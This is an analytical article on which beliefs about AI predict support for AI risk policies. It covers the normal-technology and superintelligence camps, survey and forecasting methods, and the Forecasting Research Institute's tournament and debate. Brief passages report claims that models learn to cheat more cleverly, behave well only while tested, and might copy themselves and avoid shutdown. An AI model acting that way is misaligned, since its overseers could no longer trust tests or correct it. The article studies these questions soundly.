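# Which beliefs about AI predict support for AI risk policies: evidence from surveys and forecasting tournaments

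## What people disagree about, and three beliefs said to explain it

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is and what governments should do about it. These disagreements are separate, since someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can still oppose a given law as unenforceable, and someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can support the same law to protect consumers. Researchers have looked for the causes of both disagreements by asking experts, skilled forecasters and the public what they expect and why. Three explanations come up repeatedly: beliefs about whether AI systems will have goals of their own, how soon very capable AI will arrive, and whether institutions will adapt in time. If one of these beliefs accounts for most of the disagreement, evidence about it could bring people closer together on policy. Settling all three questions might change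 the policy argument little if none of them does.

### The policy dispute in late 2026

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. The most restrictive proposals would stop or delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lays out a deal between governments to postpone it, though the political will did not exist when the paper appeared. Paul Christiano (2026) argued in a set of public lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that development should probably slow down now. Christiano co-invented a key technique behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks the odds of an AI takeover are roughly even if developers build as fast and as easily as they can.

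A much larger group wants to be able to slow AI development but does not yet want to do so. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they do not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also focuses on preparation. It proposes 23 measures, chosen partly because they would do some good even if AI never automates AI research.

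Others would leave AI development mostly alone and focus on making society better at absorbing harm (resilience) and on ordinary regulation of particular industries.

Opponents of new limits have less in common with one another. Rob Wiblin, who wants stronger rules, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that President Trump opposes both slowing frontier AI development and any binding regulation. Semafor reports criticism of slowdown plans from accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and reject the idea that superintelligence must end in disaster. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentrated power is the greatest risk, and he opposes tight central control because it would concentrate power further.

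### The normal-technology view

Much of this debate has centred on two positions since April 2025, when both were published. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small. Their claim is about how quickly AI will change society and whether people can control it. They argue that a new AI method has to be turned into a product, people and firms have to adopt the product, and organisations have to restructure around it, and that there are limits to how fast each step can happen. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production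 line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, even if the methods improve very quickly.

They treat catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against the intent of its developer or user and causes a disaster, as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Unlike nuclear war, an asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting the earth is a speculative risk in this sense, because further measurement will show whether it will hit. They doubt the danger of misalignment mostly because of how organisations behave. They argue that a system has to perform reliably on less important decisions before anyone gives it power over important ones, and that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at the less important ones.

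They therefore want governments to fund research on risks, require transparency from developers, protect whistleblowers, build early-warning systems and strengthen the defences of likely targets. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as requiring licences to build or distribute powerful models, or banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They argue that enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They also argue that if only a few models remain, a flaw in one would affect every application built on it.

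*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains how Kapoor and Narayanan would judge a proposed measure. A measure is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it restricts activity before any harm has appeared, burdens people other than those who do the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Some restrictions rank low on this scale. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US export controls on advanced chips a modest intervention, and they think voluntary testing of models before release could usefully give defenders time to prepare.

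### The superintelligence view

The second position holds that AI may soon far exceed human abilities and escape human control. Its best-known statement is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The scenario centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing AI systems, each generation speeds up the next, and capabilities jump. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group put the start of this loop 2 to 10 years away, and thinks it would end with systems so capable that present estimates of what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

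*AI 2027* was a forecast with two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which it slows, and its writers said they were not recommending anything. In July 2026 they published a recommendation, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they call Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to a slowdown that each can verify. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of the 2030 date that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) give if the two governments do nothing. In the meantime, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the model's trained parameters).

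That last part doesn't fit the usual picture of the two camps well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that defending against superintelligence means concentrating power and controlling AI centrally. Plan A needs strong central agreement on pace, but it also spreads frontier capability across far more companies than have it now. So we can't infer someone's view of every measure from their camp.

### What both camps accept

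In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for something about the near future on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find nothing. Much of the agreement depends on a distinction between AI before and after "strong AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. The statementuses a stricter standard for strong AGI, which must learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, more quickly and cheaply. Both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and accepted that if it were built and put to use within the next decade, the result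 would not be normal at all.

They agree on a fairly substantial set of policies. Both want investment in alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations, which they agree nobody has solved. They would not let today's systems control critical infrastructure on their own. They would require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors check the systems during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They want governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for rapid advances made in secret. They also agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

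The remaining disagreement over safety is narrow but has large consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other controls will contain AI even if alignment stays imperfect. Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree about weak systems but expect those controls to fail as systems become superhuman.

This overlap matters when studying policy support, meaning a person's stated approval of a specific measure. Both camps would say yes to a survey question about transparency rules or audits, so their answers would not show what divides them. Questions about a slowdown, licensing or open-weight models are more likely to show it.

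The agreement about the near future has also weakened. In the joint statement, everyone thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. By November 2026, according to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo was saying that the intelligence explosion, the runaway phase of self-improvement, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. The most influential new evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the models themselves. Anthropic redacted the most important data. OpenAI then published a fuller study of its own models, which found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

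This kind of evidence might not settle much between the camps anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they had never claimed that capabilities would stall.

### The three beliefs

AI goals are aims that a system pursues across situations and that its makers may not have chosen. Christiano thinks current training already produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. If a system can behave well while its makers are testing it and pursue something else later, passing a test is weak evidence that it is safe, so it makes sense to restrict which systems companies build. Someone who regards deception as an engineering problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, will be more content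 with testing and monitoring.

Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years may want a slowdown immediately, since passing a law and staffing an agency can easily take that long, while someone who expects it in thirty can wait for better evidence. But short timelines can also lead people to oppose a slowdown. Many people think a pause would give China the lead, as Nolan notes, and that lead matters more to someone who expects superintelligence soon.

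Institutional adaptation is how well and how fast governments, firms and the public respond to dangers from AI. Confidence in it is a reason to favour resilience and industry-by-industry regulation, while doubt is a reason to favour a slowdown that gives institutions time to catch up. Here, too, people who share a belief can favour different policies. Kapoor and Narayanan have a low opinion of the US federal government's current ability to make policy, and they think its paralysis is one reason drastic action by the president looks attractive, but they want to repair the ordinary policymaking process. Naam's distrust of institutions is different, since he sees the proposed controls themselves as a step towards totalitarianism.

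None of the three beliefs logically implies another. A person can expect AI with its own goals within five years and still trust governments to cope, and would then probably favour strict testing and licences over a halt. Another may expect AI to remain a tool indefinitely but think institutions will handle it badly, and so worry about terrorism, mass unemployment or surveillance. The journalist Derek Thompson holds a mixed view of this kind. He accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's case that AI will change the labour market slowly but rejects their case on safety. They replied to this mix of views in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They regard the combination as coherent, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

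The beliefs are logically independent, but people may not hold them independently. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the two positions as tight bundles of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, and warn that someone who picks parts from each may end up with a muddle. If most people hold the beliefs in bundles, it will be hard to tell from a survey which one matters. Definitions can also link the beliefs. In the Asterisk statement, Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as something a system achieves jointly with its environment, through feedback from the real world. On that definition, a belief about when strong AGI will arrive already includes a belief about how fast the world will adopt AI.

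### From belief to estimated risk to policy support

The usual account is that a belief about AI changes a person's estimate of the risk, which in turn changes their support for a policy. The estimate is often a probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects). For example, according to the summary that accompanies 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence is probably a few years off and that none of the default paths through it are safe, so the United States and China should agree to slow down.

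The second step, from estimated risk to policy support, depends on other beliefs too. Whether a given risk justifies a treaty also depends on whether the treaty would work, what its downsides would be, who would have the power to enforce it, and how much weight to give a probability based on personal judgement. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give such probabilities almost no weight. Two people who both put the risk at 10% can therefore want quite different laws. A belief can also affect policy support without changing estimated risk. For example, someone may oppose licensing because they think it restricts liberty, however large the risk.

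Most studies measure what people believe about AI and how likely they think a catastrophe is, but not whether the same people would support a particular policy.

The evidence comes from expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations. An expert survey asks many people in a field the same questions, often for a date or a probability. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for defined events and organisers score their accuracy, although nobody can usefully score a forecast of human extinction. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their accuracy in past tournaments. They are a useful comparison group because they have shown good judgement and usually have no career in AI. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to design questions meant to test their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight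 First Amendment Institute, recommend more of these collaborations to reduce uncertainty about AI.

Such collaborations look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. Naam gave one when an interviewer asked what would change his mind about spreading AI widely. He said he would change it if he came to believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Opponents don't always share a crux. Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* team, treats recursive self-improvement as central to the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that it is not a crux for them, because the obstacles they have in mind lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them.

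## How a study can show that one belief matters more than another

Saying that one belief about AI matters more than another can mean three things. The belief might better predict who supports a policy, which correlations across people test. Learning the truth about it might change people's estimates of the risk more, which conditional forecasts test. Or changing the belief might change people's support for a policy more, which experiments test. The same belief can rank high on one of these tests and low on another.

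### Correlations between beliefs and support

The least expensive test is a survey that asks each person about their beliefs and about a policy. A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers go together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Suppose belief in AI goals correlates 0.4 with support for licensing, belief in short timelines correlates 0.3 with it, and the two beliefs correlate 0.5 with each other. (These numbers are invented, as are those in later examples unless a source is named.) These correlations alone don't show that goals matter slightly more than timelines or that both matter a fair amount, because the two beliefs tend to go together and each one's correlation with support may partly reflect the effect of the other.

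But some people with short timelines may support licensing only because they also expect AI to have its own goals. Multiple regression deals with this by predicting support from both beliefs at once. Each belief gets a standardised weight, which is the predicted change in support when that belief rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) and the other stays the same. With two beliefs the calculation is short:

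Goals: (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

Timelines: (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.13

The timelines correlation was three quarters the size of the goals correlation, but the timelines weight was 40% of the goals weight. Together the two beliefs explain about 17% of the variance in people's support. About 8 of those 17 percentage points come from goals alone and about 1 from timelines alone. The other 8 are shared, and the survey doesn't show which belief accounts for them.

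A raw correlation of 0.3 is therefore compatible with very different weights. The timelines weight would be 0.3 if the two beliefs were uncorrelated, but zero if their correlation were 0.75.

With only two beliefs, the one with the larger raw correlation always has the larger weight, but with three it may not. Suppose distrust of institutions correlates 0.5 with support and 0.7 with belief in AI goals, and timelines are unrelated to both other beliefs. Goals and timelines still have raw correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 with support, but their weights are now 0.10 and 0.30, so timelines have the larger weight.

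A study also needs a larger sample when people who hold one belief tend to hold the other. With 100 respondents in the original example, the standard error of the difference between the two weights would be about 0.18, almost as large as the difference itself. The survey would need roughly 320 people for a difference of that size to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

Researchers also have to decide which other variables to include in the regression. If political ideology affects both a person's beliefs about AI and their support for regulation, leaving it out will make the beliefs look more important than they are. But if beliefs about AI affect policy support through estimated risk, holding that estimate constant removes the effect researchers are trying to measure. A small weight in that regression therefore doesn't mean the belief is unimportant.

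A study can also compare arguments instead of people. *Why They Disagree* (2025) paired optimistic conclusions about AI risk with pessimistic ones and classified the points where the reasoning diverged. On existential risk, 40% of these points were causal claims, against a base rate of 29%, and 26% were forecasts, against a base rate of 11%. This method finds where the arguments diverge, but someone who lost the argument at that point might still keep their conclusion.

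### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who work at or with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), collected conditional forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. Each participant gave three probabilities: that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, that a possible crux would come true, and that AI would cause the catastrophe if the crux did come true. The researchers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if the crux did not come true, because the overall forecast has to equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, each weighted by how likely its condition is.

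This method compares the same person's forecasts under different assumptions, so differences in ideology or profession between people can't produce the result. It can also show that a fact matters a lot to one person and not at all to another, which can't be seen from a single regression weight.

The main weakness is that people are predicting their own future opinions and might be wrong. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a related FRI study, proposed checking whether forecasters update as they expected once the questions start to resolve in 2030.

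A conditional forecast can also be ambiguous. Suppose someone says catastrophe is more likely if the US government regulates AI by 2030. They may think regulation is harmful, or they may think it would help but that Congress would only pass it if AI had already become alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most of their participants answered in the second way, taking into account everything the event would reveal about the world. Such an answer is a poor guide to whether the person supports the regulation.

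Two people may also imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture a system holding off a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a trivial incident that technically meets the definition.

### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) turns conditional forecasts into a single number for each person and question. It takes into account how far each answer would move the forecast and how likely each answer is. In FRI's formula, U is the ultimate question (whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100), c is a yes to the crux and ¬c is a no:

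VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different one probability is from another. For a new probability p and an old probability r, it is:

KL(p, r) = p × log(p/r) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

This is the improvement a forecaster would expect in their log score from using p instead of r, if p is right. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. FRI's published figures are consistent with base-10 logarithms. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models come up with cruxes, defines the same quantity with base 2, which makes the numbers larger but doesn't change the order of the questions.

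The simplest case is a question whose answer wouldn't change the forecast. In *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's repository of the study's data and code, a forecaster with the alias Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Her catastrophe forecast would still be 3% if that happened, so it must also be 3% if it didn't. Both KL terms are therefore zero, and so is the VOI, even if Eve thinks such an attack would be terrible.

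In an invented example with one crux, a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20%, and would move to 22% if the crux resolved yes and 18% if it resolved no. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%, and would move to 3% if yes and 0.5% if no. For these forecasts to be consistent, the concerned forecaster must think a yes is 50% likely, because 20% is halfway between 18% and 22%. The sceptic must think a yes is 20% likely, because 1% is a fifth of the way from 0.5% to 3%.

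The crux has a VOI of about 0.0005 for the concerned forecaster and 0.0017 for the sceptic, roughly three times as much. The sceptic's VOI is higher, even though a "no" would barely move their forecast in percentage points, because the formula depends on ratios as well as differences and a "yes" would triple their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a change from 15% to 18%.

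They also report VOI as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of being told whether the catastrophe will happen. Someone who is almost certain has little left to learn, so their maximum is low. For example, McCaslin and colleagues note that someone who puts the risk at one in a million can't consistently expect more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises their estimate to 0.1%. In the two-forecaster example, the crux provides 0.25% of the maximum for the concerned forecaster and 6.9% for the sceptic.

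Other measures besides VOI are reasonable, and Dai and colleagues point out that they can rank the same questions differently. They also note that measures based on likelihood ratios ignore how probable the crux is. VOI does depend on that probability, so an event that would greatly alarm a sceptic can have a very low VOI if the sceptic thinks it will almost certainly not happen.

Nobody can check the VOI of a single question afterwards either, because only one of the two answers occurs. Dai and colleagues got around this by averaging over 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities. They measured how far prices moved when each crux was resolved, but there is no similar market history for human extinction.

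### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them any closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures whether they would disagree less, on average, once they knew the answer. FRI measures the disagreement between two forecasts, a and b, by adding the divergence in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD = D now − [w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no]

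The weight w is a compromise between the two people's estimates of how likely a yes is. FRI converts both estimates to odds, takes their geometric mean (the square root of their product) and converts the result back to a probability. The concerned forecaster's 50% is odds of 1, and the sceptic's 20% is odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.5, so w is one third.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points | D |
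|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 | 0.265 |
| If yes | 22% | 3% | 19 | 0.182 |
| If no | 18% | 0.5% | 17.5 | 0.287 |
| Expected | 19.3% | 1.3% | 18 | 0.252 |

The gap should shrink from 19 percentage points to 18, or by 5.3%. The VOD is 0.013, which is 4.8% of the original disagreement. These percentages are close, but they come from opposite answers. A no brings the two forecasters closer in percentage points but pushes them further apart on FRI's scale. A yes brings them closer only on FRI's scale, because the sceptic's estimate triples. A claim that some evidence would reduce disagreement about AI risk should therefore specify the scale.

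A less obvious condition for a positive VOD is that the two people must disagree about how likely the crux is. People with consistent forecasts can't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they should change it now. The expected forecasts in the table differ from the current ones only because neither person gave the crux the compromise probability of one third. If both forecasters had given the crux the same probability, its VOD would have been zero or negative.

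Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the ideal crux with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI causes transformative economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree about how likely that growth is, with Alice giving it a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Finding out whether the growth happens would therefore remove almost all of their disagreement about extinction.

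So a question about timelines will score high on VOD if people agree that early AGI would be dangerous but disagree about whether it will come early. It will score low if they agree about when AGI will come but disagree about what it would do, however much each of them cares about timelines.

Correlated beliefs are a problem here too. Two cruxes that would each close 5% of a gap won't necessarily close 10% together, since the answer to one may reveal most of the answer to the other. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several cruxes had come true at once, so readers can't add up the scores for individual cruxes. McCaslin and colleagues did ask some superforecasters about combinations of four questions.

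Both measures concern estimated risk. To study policy support this way, a researcher would have to ask people whether they would support a particular policy if the crux came true.

### Experiments that change a belief

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to read or hear something that might change a belief, and others to read or hear something else, then compare the groups' support for a policy. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar in ideology, age and other traits, so a difference in support is evidence that the material caused it.

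It's harder to show that the intended belief was responsible. An article about AI models deceiving their testers might make readers more likely to think that AI has its own goals, but it might also make them trust AI companies less. The messenger can matter as well. In earlier experiments, personalised conversations with an AI that presented evidence reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but participants received the facts and the AI messenger together. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* separated the two, and the conversations still reduced these beliefs when people thought they were talking to a human.

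To compare two beliefs, a study must also measure how much each one changed. Suppose the article on deception raises belief in AI goals by half a standard deviation and support for licensing by 4 percentage points, while an article on rapid progress shifts beliefs about timelines by a tenth of a standard deviation and raises support by 2 points. The deception article has the larger effect, but support rises by only 8 points per standard deviation of change in beliefs about goals, compared with 20 points for timelines. Beliefs about timelines may therefore matter more but be harder to change. This conclusion assumes that each article affects support only through its intended belief, which researchers can partly check by measuring all three beliefs afterwards.

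An experiment can show that a belief strongly affects support for a policy without explaining why people currently disagree about it. If nearly everyone already holds the belief, it accounts for little of the disagreement. Results from the general public also may not apply to AI researchers, many of whom have already seen the evidence and made up their minds.

### Problems with samples and survey questions

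A low response rate distorts results mainly when the people who answer differ from those who don't, as may well happen in a survey about AI policy. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers have short timelines and half have long ones, and that exactly half of each group supports a pause, so timelines and support are unrelated. Now suppose that only 5% of the researchers with long timelines who don't support a pause answer the survey, because the subject doesn't interest them, while 20% of all the others answer. Among the respondents, 50% of people with short timelines support a pause, compared with 80% of people with long ones. This strong relationship doesn't exist among the researchers as a whole.

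Vague policy questions have the opposite effect and hide relationships. Suppose 95% of respondents agree that governments should make sure AI is safe, and respondents split evenly on whether AI will have its own goals. Even if the remaining 5% all give the same answer about AI's goals, the correlation between the two questions can't exceed 0.23.

Many surveys measure each belief with a single question, which can be unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice, with slightly different wording, whether evaluators would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median probability was 40% in a ten-minute forecast and 25% in one that took about an hour. Some of that change may reflect careful thought, but a survey would usually get only the quick answer.

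This kind of noise can create a false ranking. The correlations in the first example were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. If only 56% of the variance in answers to the timelines question reflects real differences between people, and the other questions are perfectly reliable, the true correlation between timelines and support is 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the true correlation between the two beliefs is 0.67 instead of 0.5. Both beliefs then have a weight of 0.24, so the apparent lead of goals over timelines came entirely from measurement error in the timelines question. Asking several questions about each belief and averaging the answers reduces the problem.

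Finally, policy preferences may shape beliefs. Someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to doubt the dangers that would justify it, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the belief or the preference influenced the other. The same ambiguity appears in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, where people debated either a human or an AI. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards the opponent's position, but the study could not establish whether the belief caused the shift or resulted from it.

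Expectations about policy can affect risk estimates too. Six of the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study lowered their estimates, and three of the six cited policy responses to AI as the reason. Someone who wants strict rules and expects them may report a lower risk than someone who wants the same rules but doesn't expect them. Policy views can also affect conditional forecasts, since a committed opponent of regulation can say that no evidence would change their estimate.

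An experiment can test whether policy preferences affect beliefs about a danger by describing the same danger to everyone and varying only the proposed remedy. If people who read about a ban rate the danger lower than people who read about funding for safety research, their opinion of the remedy is probably affecting their belief about the danger.

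## The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and follow-up debate

FRI applied these methods to AI risk in two linked projects. In 2022 it ran a large forecasting tournament that measured how much experts and superforecasters disagreed, and in 2023 it held a small, intensive debate to find out why.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 forecasters, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. FRI rewarded both accuracy and persuasion, so participants had reasons to listen to the other group and try to persuade them.

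The AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about the other dangers, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI.

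The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, and FRI has since checked some of those forecasts. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry, reports that a September 2025 follow-up showed both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. That figure is second-hand, but both groups also underestimated progress in a forecast that is easy to check. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

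The more worried group was therefore closer on this question, though still five years out. That is weak evidence about extinction. A difference between two group medians doesn't show that the individuals who foresaw fast progress also gave high risks, and someone who was wrong about maths competitions could still be right that AI won't kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the same problem about their own questions for 2030, and leave open how much a good record on those should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

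### The 2023 debate

Readers of the results suggested several reasons why so few participants had changed their minds. Scott Alexander suspected that many had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Others thought the teams had stopped engaging with each other as the tournament went on.

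FRI responded with an adversarial collaboration that had fewer people, more time and AI as the only subject. Rosenberg and colleagues reported on it in 2024, and a version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in December 2025.

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. For the 11-member concerned group, FRI sought people likely to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field.

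An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants debated its likelihood on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics had extra preparation, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this century decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

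| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly towards each other, but the sceptics' mean fell even though their median rose. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six credited policy responses to AI, so they can't be counted as persuaded by the sceptics. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to react. The largest single change, from 60% to 30%, came from a participant who thought the shift in public attitudes had made a slowdown more likely.

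Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two groups might have failed to understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about more than AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, each group listed the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants fairly described the sceptics' case that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for expecting it are mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned group worried about the difficulty of alignment, the speed of progress and the commercial pressure on developers. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main reason the groups disagreed, but in their conclusion they call it strong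 evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary noted that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case omitted the first item in the group's own version, that survival requires many things to go right. But only one concerned participant had listed that argument in the survey, so the omission is weak evidence about how well the sceptics understood the group's case.

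The project also tested the sceptics' views more thoroughly than the concerned group's, because the sceptics did more reading and spent more than twice as many hours on it. It's therefore hard to argue that they stayed sceptical because nobody had shown them the case for concern. The concerned group, however, might have moved further after another 50 hours with the sceptics' arguments.

Failure to converge is also fairly normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. The most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem, with no clear winner. The sample included only people who had completed a collaboration, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

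### What could narrow the gap by 2030

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and also considered some that AI experts had proposed for FRI's conditional-trees study. FRI chose 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. All but one of the 37 concerned events by 2030. The conditional-trees study, by McCaslin and colleagues, arranges such questions into a tree of conditional probabilities. Like the debate, it was a search for events that would be informative about AI risk, which is a different task from measuring how much each long-term belief contributes to disagreement.

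The most useful question for narrowing disagreement is whether METR, or a similar group, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's value with the median pair of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Blake, a sceptic (the names are aliases), put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if the evaluators reported these abilities and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would stay near 0.2% either way. The gap of 22.7 percentage points would therefore grow to about 30 or shrink to about 19. Using a compromise between the pair's probabilities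 for each answer, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to shrink by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

Even 1.2 points slightly overstates the reduction. The 5% is a reduction on FRI's logarithmic scale, but the 1.2 points comes from applying that percentage to 22.7 points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly in percentage points gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

Most of the expected agreement would come from a "no" answer. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without these abilities appearing, while the sceptics already expect a "no" and would barely change their estimates. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, still far below the concerned group's.

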